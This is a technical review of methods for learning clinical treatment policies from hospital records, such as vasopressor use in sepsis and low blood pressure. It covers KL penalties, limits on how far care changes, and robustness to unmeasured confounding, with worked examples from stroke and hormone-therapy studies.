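The estimates are almost unbiased and the coverage is close to 95%. With 500 repetitions, coverage has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the 98% probably reflects true coverage above 95%, and the 93% may reflect true coverage slightly below it. These differences are consistent with errors in the estimated standard deviation, which was 18% too large at γ = 0.01 and 6% too small at γ = 6.

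The three rows have the same patients, reward and best policy, and differ only in γ. Raising γ from 0.01 to 6 moves the target from −6.33 to 0.03. The formula from the sepsis section, β = b + δ/γ, approximates the target in the last two rows. In that formula, δ is the slope of the benefit, not the exponent in the weights. The benefit falls by 1 for each unit of the second characteristic, so the formula gives 0.2 − 1/γ, which is about −0.13 at γ = 3 and 0.03 at γ = 6. At γ = 0.01 it gives −99.8 instead of −6.33, because it was derived for the other order of the KL divergence, and the two orders agree only when the change in policy is small.

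By this formula, the target changes sign at γ = 5. An analyst who used γ = 3 would report that patients with a higher value should receive the drug less often, and one who used γ = 6 would report a weak tendency in the opposite direction. Both intervals could be correct, because each estimates the coefficient of the best compromise with current care for its own γ. The coefficient of the best policy lies far outside both. The direction of the change from 0.2 is more dependable than the sign, since the change is downward in every row.

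A larger γ doesn't necessarily strengthen the evidence for a change, either. As γ rises from 3 to 6, the interval narrows only from 0.27 to 0.25, while the distance between the target and current care roughly halves, from 0.33 to 0.17.

The simulation is an easier problem than intensive care. At the first decision, the simulated clinicians treated nearly every patient with a probability between about 33% and 67%, so extreme weights were rare. The coverage test also assumed that the method had selected the second characteristic. It therefore checks the interval calculation, but not how the whole procedure performs with nine correlated characteristics and a treatment that few patients receive.

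### Two decisions in the first 45 minutes

The hospital study used the same unit and entry rule as the one-decision study. The first decision came 15 minutes after entry and the second at 30 minutes. Each decision's reward is the MAP at the end of the interval that follows it, so the value of a policy is the average sum of two pressures. Weisenthal and colleagues stopped at two decisions because early stabilisation matters most and many patients would have died or left the unit before a tenth decision.

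The paper reports 11,715 patients after excluding 39 who left within 45 minutes. However, the training quarter (1,176 patients), test quarter (1,176) and second half (2,352) add up to 4,704. Elsewhere, the paper reports that eleven patients left early, and subtracting eleven from the 4,715 patients who started the one-decision study gives exactly 4,704. The figure of 11,715 is therefore probably left over from a different version of the analysis. It appears in both the 2023 version and the 2026 revision.

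The method selected only MAP, as in the one-decision study. With γ = 25, the second half of the patients gave these results:

| | Coefficient on MAP | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | −0.070 | −0.159 to 0.019 |
| Suggested policy | 0.132 | −0.136 to 0.400 |

The other eight coefficients were set equal to b. Under current care, a rise of one standard deviation in MAP multiplies the odds of treatment by 0.93. Under the suggested policy, it multiplies them by 1.14, but the confidence interval runs from 0.87 to 1.49.

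The suggested policy's interval includes zero, so the data do not establish that the policy should treat patients with higher pressure more readily. The interval also includes −0.070, the estimate for current care, so the data do not clearly establish that the coefficient should change. Weisenthal and colleagues describe the interval as shifted towards positive values, with considerable margins on both sides.

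The two coefficients differ by 0.202, and a direct test would use an interval for that difference. The table does not give one, but the intervals for the two coefficients allow a rough calculation, since they imply standard errors of 0.137 and 0.045. If the two estimates were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 0.144, an interval from −0.08 to 0.48, and a p-value of about 0.16.

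The estimates are not independent, because they come from the same patients and the KL penalty pulls one towards the other. A positive correlation would make the estimate of the difference more precise, but it would have to exceed about 0.8 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the error in the suggested coefficient were the error in b plus unrelated noise, the correlation would be 0.33.

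If the true difference is 0.202 and the errors are independent, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 9,400 patients in the second half, or almost 19,000 in total, which is four times as many as the study had.

The selection of MAP adds little to this evidence. The one-standard-error rule is easy to meet, and the algorithm applies it to the same patients used to fit the policy, which tends to make the policy look better than it is. The one-decision study also selected MAP, but from essentially the same patients.

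The uncertainty is larger in practice than it looks from the coefficients. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the average patient's MAP is about seven standard deviations above zero. If an average patient has a 10% chance of treatment under current care, a change of 0.202 in the coefficient raises that chance to 32%. At the lower end of the suggested policy's confidence interval the chance would be 6%, and at the upper end 76%. A hospital that adopted this small change on this evidence would not know whether it would treat slightly fewer patients or most of them.

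### Uncertainty outside the interval

The interval covers chance variation in which patients entered the database, including its effect on the estimate of b. It does not account for errors in anything else, including the choice of γ and the reward. If the reward were survival, the interval would have a different target, and the interval from −0.136 to 0.400 does not show where that target would be.

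The model of the clinicians' behaviour is a particular concern with two decisions because it assumes that, among patients with the same measurements, already being on a vasopressor does not affect the next decision. In practice, clinicians who have just started the drug will usually still be giving it 15 minutes later, and the nine characteristics do not record earlier treatment.

Suppose that, among patients whose measurements stay the same, clinicians give the drug to 10% at the first decision. At the second, they continue it in 90% of those patients and start it in 5% of the rest, so 9% of patients receive the drug both times. A model that ignores earlier treatment uses the average treatment rate of 11.75% per decision, which gives a probability of 0.1175², or 1.4%, for receiving the drug twice. Dividing by 1.4% instead of 9% makes these patients' importance weights about 6.5 times too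 large. The weights of patients who start and then stop are about ten times too small.

The calibration curve would not reveal the problem, because Weisenthal and colleagues drew it by treating the two decisions as separate observations, and in this example the model's average prediction of 11.75% is exactly right. They acknowledge that the assumption would be hard to relax in general. Adding the previous treatment to the state as a tenth characteristic would partly fix the problem.

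The interval also doesn't account for unmeasured confounding. Weisenthal and colleagues consider the assumption of no unmeasured confounding more problematic than consistency or no interference, and they suggest adjusting for more of the characteristics in the database. The formula β = b + δ/γ gives a rough idea of how large the error could be. Suppose an unmeasured cause of low blood pressure distorts the apparent benefit of treatment by 2.5 mmHg for each standard deviation of MAP. With γ = 25, this moves the coefficient by 0.1. The current interval extends 0.268 on either side of the estimate, so an error of this size could easily fit within it. With a hundred times as many patients, the interval would extend only 0.027 on either side, but the error would still be 0.1.

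## Limiting change to a few situations or to familiar treatments

Changing one coefficient gives clinicians a single difference to consider, but it can alter every patient's care. A change can also be small if it affects only a few kinds of patient, or if the new policy uses only treatments that clinicians already give to similar patients. Researchers have developed methods for both kinds of change, and neither requires a logistic policy.

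### A budget for changed decisions

In *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022) start from the explanation they want a user to receive, which is a list of the situations in which the new policy acts differently from the old one, with the old action, the new action and the expected effect on outcomes (better, worse or unknown).

To produce this list, they look for diverging states, which meet two conditions:

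1. The two policies have different most likely actions there, or the probabilities of those actions differ by more than a set threshold.
2. The most likely next state, or its probability, also differs, so the choice has consequences.

In hospital records this check could flag thousands of states. Yao and colleagues therefore label each flagged state with its pair of old and new actions, then train a classifier to predict the labels using short and/or rules that describe readable regions. For example, a region where the new policy gives a vasopressor and the old one does not might be "MAP above 55 and lactate above 4". They also compute a confidence interval for outcomes under the new policy, and call the difference unknown if the estimate for current care falls inside it. Users can pick outcomes that the policy did not optimise, so a doctor could check the effect on kidney function even when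 the reward is MAP.

If two policies differ in many regions, the explanation is still long, so Yao and colleagues also limit the changes while searching for a policy. A decision costs 1 if it departs from the clinicians' most common choice in that state, and 0 otherwise. They then solve

maximise Σ x(s, a) R(s, a), subject to Σ x(s, a) C(s, a) ≤ κ

Here x(s, a) is the expected number of times a patient reaches state s and receives action a, C is the cost and κ is the budget. Further constraints make the visits to each state equal the patients who start there plus those who arrive from other states. The objective and constraints are linear in x, so ordinary linear programming would work, but the resulting policy may choose between actions at random. To get one fixed action per state, Yao and colleagues add a yes-or-no variable for each state and action, which makes the problem a mixed-integer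 programme.

This requires a finite list of states, but blood pressure varies continuously. When states are continuous, the user has to supply candidate policies from experts or another algorithm. Each region where a candidate diverges from current care becomes one state of a smaller problem, and solving the programme determines which regions to change.

The budget κ limits the number of changed decisions per patient, which is not quite the same as limiting the length of the explanation. A rule for a situation that arises in one of every hundred patients adds 0.01 to that number, while a rule for a situation that arises in half of them adds 0.5. Twenty rare rules can therefore fit into a budget that a single common rule would exceed.

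The cost also doesn't measure how divided clinicians are. If they treat 51% of patients in a given state, a policy that treats all of them has zero cost, although it changes the care of almost half. With κ = 0, the method returns a policy that always follows the majority.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on a navigation task and a toy problem with 11 states and two actions, not on patients. In their example, the new policy differs from the old one in two states. Runs from six possible starting states pass through the first of these and runs from two pass through the second, so changing the action in the first state uses three times as much of the budget. As κ increased, the method found every intermediate policy between the current one and the best one. Policy iteration, a standard algorithm that repeatedly makes the changes that help most, found only some of them.

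In the navigation task, a point moves in steps of 0.1 towards a goal worth 10. The current policy stays in a band the user prefers and collects only the reward at the goal. The best policy detours through two boxes worth 5 and 7, for a total of 22, minus a tiny cost per step, and the explanation lists three changes. With κ = 2, the method found a policy that collects less reward than the best policy but stays in the band for longer. Policy iteration found only the best policy. These results show that the optimisation works on small problems, but Yao and colleagues did not test whether people understand the explanations, and they leave healthcare to future work.

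### Situations where clinicians already disagree

Two studies that share authors with this work apply a similar idea to patients with low blood pressure. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* looks for states in which clinicians treated similar patients differently. A treatment counts as an option in a state if at least 20 very similar recorded cases received it, and a state with more than one option is a decision point. The researchers grouped these points into 33 clusters and, for each cluster, chose among no treatment, fluids, a vasopressor, or both.

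The table has only 33 rows, so intensive care doctors could read it in full and judge whether each recommendation made sense or might come from a confounder. The estimated value rose from −1.11 under current care to about −0.94 under each of the three policies. Their effective sample sizes were about 1,900 out of 3,914 test stays, kept high partly by capping the largest weights.

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) goes further and leaves most decisions to the clinician. Its policy recommends a treatment only if enough similar cases received it and those cases did at least as well, on average, as similar cases overall. With a minimum of 50 cases, the policy deferred to clinicians more than 95% of the time on real records of low blood pressure. It was the only one of the four methods compared that had a higher estimated value than current care.

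Sharma and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse than current care such a policy can be. The limit tightens as the minimum number of cases rises, but it is still loose at realistic sizes. For a single decision with 100 qualifying state-treatment combinations, a minimum of 50 cases and 95% confidence, their formula allows a loss of up to 39% of the largest possible value. The stronger practical argument for deferring is that it leaves a doctor few recommendations to check.

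### Following the most common treatments

Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, leave the number of affected patients open and restrict the treatments instead. They first fit decision trees that predict what clinicians do. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of simple questions, and each final group, or leaf, contains patients whom clinicians treated similarly. The new policy then considers only the k most common treatments in the patient's leaf:

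π(a | s) = π_b(a | s) / Z if a is among the k most common, and 0 otherwise

Z is the combined share of those k treatments. With k = 1, the policy always gives the most common treatment, and when k equals the total number of treatments, it reproduces current care.

Patients often stay on the treatment they already have, and most of the questions in a single decision tree go toward predicting this. Matsson and colleagues therefore use one tree for the first treatment, another for whether a patient later switches, and a third for what the patient switches to. Modelling the previous treatment avoids the error described earlier for two vasopressor decisions, where ignoring the previous treatment distorted the weights. The trees predicted treatment about as well as a neural network that used the full history. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the trees scored 94.9 for arthritis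 and 86.8 for sepsis, while the network scored 91.8 and 88.1.

The choice of k controls overlap. A patient who received one of the k treatments has a weight of 1/Z, and everyone else has a weight of zero, so the effective sample size for one decision is Z times the number of patients. If clinicians choose among four treatments 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time, the effective sample size is 50% of the patients for k = 1, 80% for k = 2 and 95% for k = 3. Over six such decisions, it falls to 1.6%, 26% and 74%.

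The restriction also limits one of the two KL divergences, since KL(π‖π_b) equals −log Z.

None of this uses outcomes, so Matsson and colleagues add an outcome-guided version that picks the treatment with the best average outcome among the k most common. It resembles best-of-N selection, but it chooses from a fixed shortlist instead of random proposals. In this version, a larger k reduces overlap. If the policy always picks the third treatment in the example, the matching patients have a weight of 6.7 per decision.

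The arthritis data came from a US registry and covered 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, eight treatment options and visits several months apart. The reward was 10 minus a disease activity score, so a higher value means milder disease. The sepsis data covered the first 24 hours of care for 11,482 patients in MIMIC-III, with 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. Matsson and colleagues compared their policies with random treatment and four learned policies. Two of the four, including batch-constrained Q-learning, came from algorithms designed to stay near the recorded data. The table gives averages over 50 random splits of the data, with effective sample sizes (ESS).

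| Policy | Arthritis value | ESS | Sepsis value | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current care | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment (k = 1) | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Two most common | 0.0 | 566 | 74.6 | 278 |
| Three most common | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best outcome among two | 1.2 | 19 | 80.7 | 15.5 |
| Best outcome among three | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 6.9 |
| Four learned policies | −1.8 to 0.0 | 3.0 to 7.3 | 67.3 to 89.3 | 1.7 to 19.3 |
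| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

The best-supported gains are modest. Always giving the most common arthritis treatment lowers the estimated disease score from 11.1 to 9.3, which crosses the threshold of 10 between moderate and low activity. In sepsis, a value of 71.6 corresponds to a mortality of 14.2%, and choosing among the three most common treatments lowers mortality to 12.5%.

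Surprisingly, a policy can improve on current care without using outcome data. The majority of doctors may usually be right, but the same result would appear if doctors reserved unusual treatments for patients who looked worse in ways the records do not show. Suppose 80% of the patients in a leaf receive the usual treatment and 10% of them die, while the rest receive something else and 20% of them die. Mortality in the leaf is 12%, but the estimate for always giving the usual treatment is 10%, even if the treatments work equally well. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that confounders may be missing and consider this especially serious for the outcome-guided policies, whose estimated value it could inflate.

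Another result suggests caution with the arthritis estimates. When Matsson and colleagues raised the probability of switching treatment, estimated disease activity also fell for most values of k, though the estimates had much higher variance. Since the majority choice is usually to continue the current treatment, continuing more consistently and switching more often both appeared to help.

### Why some policies have a range instead of a score

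Random treatment has the highest estimated value in the sepsis column, equivalent to a mortality of about 1%. This implausible figure results from an effective sample size of only 1.6. It is harder to decide what score such a policy should get, because the records contain almost no patients treated that way.

Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, argue for reporting a range of estimates rather than a single one. They studied ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark that turns MIMIC-III into a simulated hospital with 713 patient states and 25 treatments. Its creators estimated a treatment's effect in a state only if clinicians gave it there more than 20 times, which left 15,587 of the 17,825 state-treatment combinations (87%) without an estimate. By default, the simulator treats each of these as the average of the treatments that do have estimates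 in that state, while an alternative setting has the patient die.

Under the default rule, 78.0% of patients survive under random treatment and 78.2% under the clinicians' policy. Under the alternative, the figures are 0.8% and 41.6%. The benchmark's estimates for well-recorded treatments are identical under both rules, so they cannot show which rule's survival figures are right.

Alif and colleagues prove that the two rules can serve as the ends of a range. If death is the worst outcome, the rule that the patient dies gives the lowest possible value whatever the rare treatments really do. The averaging rule gives the highest value, provided that the rare treatments have no hidden benefit, meaning that they are no better than the average of the well-recorded ones. Without that assumption, the highest possible survival is

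lowest survival + p

where p is the probability that the policy uses at least one rarely given treatment during a stay. This corresponds to a world in which every such treatment saves the patient.

| Policy | p | Lowest survival | Highest, no hidden benefit | Highest, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, well-recorded treatments only | 0 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Same algorithm, unrestricted | 13.3% | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
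| Clinicians | 47.6% | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random treatment | 98.9% | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

One policy reliably beats another if its lowest value is above the other's highest. In the first row, the restricted version's lowest value is 80.3%. This is above the unrestricted version's highest value if there is no hidden benefit (80.2%), but not without that assumption (83.8%). The clinicians' range is wide partly because the benchmark's simulator has discarded what happened after the rarer treatments. A hospital can count how many of its own patients survived.

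Alif and colleagues applied this test to policies from 20 methods, each trained on 50 simulated datasets. Only 6.6% of the comparisons in which at least one policy used rarely given treatments had a certain winner without further assumptions. Assuming no hidden benefit raised this to 46.3%, but allowing for a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit lowered it to 24.9%. The assumption of no hidden benefit is also weakest when nearly all clinicians avoid a treatment that works, which is where a new policy would be most useful.

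A test of the method used a sepsis simulator whose true behaviour was known. With the exact effects of the well-recorded treatments, none of the method's 152,237 certain winners was wrong. When those effects were estimated from simulated hospital stays, as they must be in a real benchmark, 10.6% were wrong. When the data omitted patients' diabetes status, which the simulated physician could see, the error rate was 43.7%, compared with 7.5% when the data included it. A policy that keeps to familiar treatments therefore avoids one source of uncertainty, but sampling error and missing confounders can still make its single score wrong.

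### One decision under three constraints

The following invented example compares the kinds of small change. A hospital sorts patients with low blood pressure into four groups of equal size, by whether MAP is mildly or very low and whether lactate is normal or high. The benefit of a vasopressor is its effect on final MAP minus a penalty for side effects. The last four columns give the percentage of each group that receives the drug.

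| Group | MAP | Lactate | Benefit | Clinicians | One coefficient changed | One situation changed | Most common treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | mildly low | normal | −1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| B | mildly low | high | +4 | 40% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| C | very low | normal | −1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| D | very low | high | +3 | 80% | 96% | 80% | 100% |

A logistic policy fits the clinicians' percentages exactly. If the new policy may change only one coefficient, as under relative sparsity, it could increase the weight on lactate. A doctor would be told to give high lactate more weight, so that the odds of treatment are six times what they were, and would need a calculator to apply this advice. Out of 400 patients, 40 more in group B and 16 more in group D would receive the drug, and the average benefit per patient would rise by 0.52.

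If only one situation may change and clinicians decide the rest, the advice is to give the vasopressor when pressure is only mildly low but lactate is high. The 60 extra patients treated are all in group B, and the average benefit rises by 0.60. This advice is the easiest to remember, but a patient just above the lactate cut-off always receives the drug, while one just below it usually does not.

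Under the most-common-treatment rule, clinicians do what most of their colleagues do, which is to treat patients with very low pressure and no one else. This rule changes the care of 120 patients, more than either of the other rules, and lowers the average benefit by 0.30 because the majority choice is wrong in groups B and C. The outcome-guided version with k = 2 is unrestricted because there are only two options. It treats everyone with high lactate and nobody else, which gives the largest possible gain of 0.95.

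With a budget of 0.25 changed decisions per patient, the optimisation that Yao and colleagues propose would treat all of group B and follow the majority everywhere else, for a gain of 0.70. It would change the care of 140 patients. All 100 patients in group B count against the budget as departures from the clinicians' most common choice, including the 40 who already received the drug, but the 80 patients whose care changes in the other groups do not. The explanation would include the shift in group C, from 60% to 100%, only if the threshold for differences in probability were below 40 percentage points.

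The constraints also differ when few patients have received a treatment. Suppose clinicians had treated only 1% of group B and those patients happened to do well. The same sixfold increase in odds would raise treatment to about 6%. A rule that changes treatment in one situation could raise it to 100%, because a change counts the same however many cases support it, unless the analyst also sets a minimum number of cases, as Sharma and colleagues do. The most-common-treatment rule would never give the drug to this group.

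Nine characteristics with one cut-off each define 512 situations. If these were equally common, changing treatment in one would affect 0.2% of patients, so changing only a few may not improve care much. Changing one coefficient affects far more patients, but it assumes that the same change in odds suits all of them.

A doctor who suspects a missing confounder can investigate it most easily when the policy changes treatment in a single situation. The doctor can ask colleagues why they withheld the drug from 60% of patients with mildly low pressure and high lactate. If many of those patients were bleeding, the apparent benefit of 4 points may not be real. If the lactate coefficient changes instead, the doctor has to ask about groups B and D together, and the reasons may differ between them. The doctor has less to question with the most-common-treatment rule, because it doesn't depend on the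 drug working better in one group than in another.

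## Stroke and hormone therapy: changing a policy when confounders may be missing

A doctor can ask colleagues why they withheld a drug, but they may have acted on an impression they have forgotten or never put into words. In an invented example, a treatment raises a health score by 10 points in half of a hospital's patients and lowers it by 10 in the other half. Untreated patients score 0. Clinicians can usually tell the two groups apart at the bedside, so they treat 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, but the hospital records nothing that distinguishes them.

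| Policy | Value estimated from the records | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Actual care | 4 | 4 |
| Treat everyone | 8 | 0 |
| Treat 60%, chosen at random | 4.8 | 0 |
| Treat 50%, chosen at random | 4 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 |

Under actual care, 45% of all patients are treated and gain 10 points, and 5% are treated and lose 10, so the average across all patients is 4. The treated patients average 8 and the untreated 0. An analyst who assumes no unmeasured confounders will conclude that the treatment raises the average patient's outcome by 8 points, when its true average effect is zero.

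The 50% row is the troubling one for methods that stay close to current care. Half of the patients received the treatment, so the fitted standard-of-care policy gives everyone a 50% chance of treatment. That policy is perfectly calibrated, and a suggested policy identical to it has a KL divergence of zero and no changed coefficients. But a computer that treated patients at random at this rate would lose all 4 points, because it would treat both groups equally often. Importance weighting gives the suggested policy a value of 4 because every weight is 1, but 4 is the value of the clinicians' actual decisions, not of the policy fitted to them. Leaving the decision to clinicians, as the method of Sharma and colleagues usually does, would keep the 4 points.

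The potential loss depends on the clinicians' skill. If they treated 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, actual care would average only 1. Manski (2018), in *Reasonable Patient Care Under Uncertainty*, shows that a guideline based on fewer patient characteristics than clinicians can see may do worse than their own decisions, if they judge the likely outcomes correctly. One example is an online cardiovascular risk calculator that leaves out obesity, job stress and exercise. But Manski also reviews psychological research in which statistical predictions usually beat clinical judgement, even when the clinicians had more information. That research does not establish which system is better overall, since clinicians may know more about a patient and still choose badly.

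### How far closeness limits the error

A policy that stays close to current care does limit one kind of error. Let π and π_b be the probabilities of treatment under the suggested and the fitted standard-of-care policy, Δ the true average benefit for patients with given characteristics, and Δ_rec the benefit estimated from the records. The estimated gain from switching policies is the average of (π − π_b) × Δ_rec, and the true gain is the average of (π − π_b) × Δ. The error in the estimated gain is therefore

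E[(π − π_b) × (Δ_rec − Δ)]

If confounding never distorts the benefit by more than B in either direction, then

|error| ≤ B × E|π − π_b| ≤ B × √(KL/2)

The second step uses Pinsker's inequality, which holds whichever policy comes first in the KL divergence. The KL divergence here is averaged over patients.

In the example, B is 8. A policy that treats 60% of patients has an estimated gain of 0.8 over the fitted policy but a true gain of zero. Its KL divergence from the fitted policy is 0.020 nats, so the limit on the error is also 0.8. If the policy treats everyone, the error is 4. The limit on the error rises quickly as the policy moves away from the fitted one. At 1.20 nats, the maximum divergence for the best of eight proposals in the sepsis study, the error for a single decision can be as large as 0.77B.

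The difficulty is that nobody knows B, and the records cannot reveal it.

Sparsity alone gives no such limit, because a single coefficient can move a patient's chance of treatment from 50% to almost 0 or 100%. The size of the changes does give one, since a logistic probability moves by at most a quarter of the change in the log-odds:

|π − π_b| ≤ ¼ × Σ_k |β_k − b_k| × |s_k|

This limit can be loose. If MAP is seven standard deviations above zero, as in the earlier illustration, the limit allows a shift of up to 35 percentage points when its coefficient changes by 0.2.

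These limits apply to the comparison with the fitted standard-of-care policy. Compared with actual care, a hospital that automates the decision also loses any benefit from the clinicians' unrecorded knowledge. In the example, that loss is 4 points, and no choice of γ or λ recovers it.

### Putting a number on hidden confounding

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, replace the unknown B with an assumption about how strongly unrecorded factors influenced treatment. Let e be a patient's true probability of treatment, given everything that affected the clinicians' decision, and π_b the probability given the recorded characteristics alone. The sensitivity parameter Γ limits the ratio of the two odds:

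1/Γ ≤ [e/(1 − e)] / [π_b/(1 − π_b)] ≤ Γ

Γ = 1 means no unmeasured confounding. With Γ = 2 and a recorded probability of 50%, the true probability can be anywhere from 33% to 67%. In the example, clinicians treat one group at odds of 9 to 1 and the other at 1 to 9, while the recorded odds are even, so Γ is 9. In the earlier invented example, the missing confounder was whether sepsis or bleeding had caused the low pressure, and Γ would need to be almost 5.

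A limit on the odds is also a limit on the inverse probability weights. If a patient's recorded weight is w = 1/π_b, the true weight lies between 1 + (w − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(w − 1). With w = 2 and Γ = 3, that is between 1.33 and 4. The analyst then looks for the weights within these limits that make the new policy look worst compared with a baseline policy. Here, that means giving a weight of 4 to the treated patients who did badly and 1.33 to those who did well. The weighted average among the treated falls from 8 to

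(0.9 × 1.33 × 10 − 0.1 × 4 × 10) / (0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × 4) = 5

In real data, finding the worst weights only requires sorting the patients and finding a cut-off, with the highest allowed weights on one side and the lowest on the other. For a logistic policy, Kallus and Zhou alternate between finding these weights and adjusting the policy's coefficients to improve its result under those weights. They keep the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the baseline.

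| Γ | Lowest average effect of treatment | Robust policy, with "treat no one" as baseline | KL penalty around the recorded 50%, γ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | treat everyone | treat 60% |
| 3 | 5.0 | treat everyone | treat 60% |
| 9 | 0 | no gain over the baseline | treat 60% |
| 12 | −1.4 | treat no one | treat 60% |

As Γ grows, more treatments could be harmful in the worst case, and the policy returns to the baseline. Kallus and Zhou prove that if the true confounding is no stronger than the chosen Γ, the policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of patients. The proof also requires bounded outcomes and a version of positivity for the true treatment probabilities.

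A fixed KL penalty doesn't depend on how much confounding the analyst suspects. With γ = 20, the penalized policy raises the probability of treatment from 50% to 60% whether the analyst suspects no confounding or a great deal. The same is true of a fixed L1 penalty. In a policy with one coefficient, which sets everyone's log-odds of treatment, the estimated value rises by 2 points per unit of the coefficient when the probability of treatment is 50%. An L1 penalty with weight λ = 1.5 therefore doesn't stop the coefficient from moving. If the analyst uses the lowest effect for Γ = 3 instead, the slope is 1.25, which is less than λ, and the coefficient stays where it is. An analyst could therefore keep the penalties to limit how much care changes, and replace the estimated value with the worst-case gain for a chosen Γ to account for doubts about the evidence.

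### Which baseline the guarantee protects

The choice of baseline affects the result. If there is no unmeasured confounding, the policy with the highest value is also the one with the largest gain over any baseline. With Γ above 1 the two can differ. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* writes the gain for one patient as

(π − π₀) × (Y(1) − Y(0))

where π₀ is the baseline's probability of treatment and Y(1) and Y(0) are the patient's outcomes with and without it. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) maximises the worst case of this gain for any chosen baseline. Patients whom both policies treat alike contribute nothing to it, however badly confounding distorts the estimated effect for them.

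Kallus and Zhou say the baseline is usually the current standard of care, but their framework requires it to be a rule based on recorded characteristics, such as treating no one or following a published guideline. The clinicians in the example follow no such rule. If the baseline is "treat no one", the framework guarantees that patients will average at least 0, but they already average 4. Using the fitted 50% policy as the baseline does not help, because its true value is also 0.

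The records contain the average outcome under actual care, so an analyst can compare the new policy with it directly. The lowest possible value of treating everyone stays above 4 only while Γ is below about 3.9. An analyst who considered a Γ of 5 plausible would not replace the clinicians' decisions with the new policy, although the method would still recommend treating everyone over treating no one.

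*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) later improved the estimation. In its simulations, the new estimator stayed robust as confounding grew stronger, while the one from Kallus and Zhou did not.

### Heparin after a stroke

The first version of the paper included an experiment with data from the International Stroke Trial, a randomised trial of drugs that reduce clotting. Kallus and Zhou used 7,233 patients. One third had received aspirin plus high-dose heparin, and the rest had received aspirin alone. They combined death, further strokes, side effects and recovery at six months into one score, and heparin was harmful on average by that score. The baseline policy was never to give heparin.

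They then deliberately introduced confounding by removing from the training data the 10% of heparin patients with the worst outcomes and the 10% of aspirin-only patients with the best, which made heparin look better than it was. They repeated this for ten random draws, with about 2,430 training patients each, and tested the learned policies on held-out patients from the original randomised data.

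With Γ close to 1, the robust policy performed much like an ordinary one that assumes no unmeasured confounding. As Γ increased, it began to improve on never giving heparin. For Γ between about 1.35 and 1.65, it assigned 1% to 20% of patients a probability of heparin above 40%. These patients had a higher risk of death according to a prognosis score that the algorithm did not use. Above a Γ of about 2.5, the policy had essentially returned to the baseline, and its apparent benefit came from five or six patients.

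Kallus and Zhou conclude that the method treats exactly the patients who stand to benefit, but the experiment cannot establish this. The systematic review they cite found little benefit from drugs like heparin and noted a lack of trial evidence on the highest-risk patients, so it does not settle whether those patients benefit.

The artificial confounding also violates the method's assumption. Patients who would have had one of the worst outcomes on heparin could appear in the training data only if they had not received it, so their true probability of treatment is zero, which is impossible under any finite Γ. The guarantee therefore does not cover this experiment, but the improvement is evidence that the method can help even when its model of confounding is wrong.

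### Hormone therapy: learning from one study and testing on another

Hormone therapy after menopause allowed a more realistic test, because the Women's Health Initiative ran an observational study and a randomised trial side by side. In the observational study, women on hormones had 40 to 50% less coronary heart disease. In the trial, hormones increased the disease so much that the investigators stopped the hormone arm early, and prescriptions later fell by 80%. A common explanation is that women who chose hormones also tended to exercise and eat well, and the data did not fully capture these habits.

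Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and tested them on 13,594 women in the trial. The treatment was oestrogen plus progestin, and the baseline policy treated no one. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, with an invented bonus for treatment to represent benefits such as relief from menopausal symptoms. A bonus of 0.93 counts taking hormones as equivalent to a fall of 0.93 mmHg. They varied the bonus because no single figure is correct.

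The next table shows the change in the average outcome compared with treating no one. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Bonus for treatment (mmHg) | Γ = 1.05 | Γ = 1.20 | Γ = 1.28 | Γ = 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.26 | +0.08 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.79 | +0.86 | −0.51 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.93 | +0.24 | −0.47 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1.43 | −0.18 | +0.21 | +0.51 | 0.00 |
| 1.50 | −0.37 | −0.30 | +0.09 | 0.00 |

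The middle rows show the pattern that Kallus and Zhou hoped for. A policy that almost ignores hidden confounding does harm, a moderate Γ gives a small improvement, and a large Γ returns the policy to the baseline. When the bonus is small, there is little to gain from treating anyone, but when it is large, ignoring the confounding works better than guarding against it, because most women should receive the treatment anyway.

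The range of useful Γ values is narrow. With a bonus of 0.93, the policy was 0.08 mmHg worse than the baseline at Γ = 1.13 and 0.21 mmHg better at Γ = 1.15. By Γ = 1.28, the benefit had disappeared. An analyst without a trial to check against would have to choose Γ in advance.

Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out each recorded characteristic in turn to see how much the odds of treatment change. In this study, most changes were by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, but leaving out characteristics such as age caused larger changes. An analyst who believes that no missing factor matters as much as age might therefore protect against a Γ of about 1.2. That belief is still a judgement about something unmeasured, and in the sepsis and bleeding example, the missing diagnosis could affect treatment far more than any laboratory value in the database.

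They also suggest training a policy for each of several values of Γ and plotting each policy's worst-case result when the true confounding is stronger or weaker than assumed. The plot shows how much performance a policy gives up for protection against confounding. In their data, training with Γ = 1.14 kept the worst case safe up to a true Γ of about 1.2 and gave up little if the confounding was weaker.

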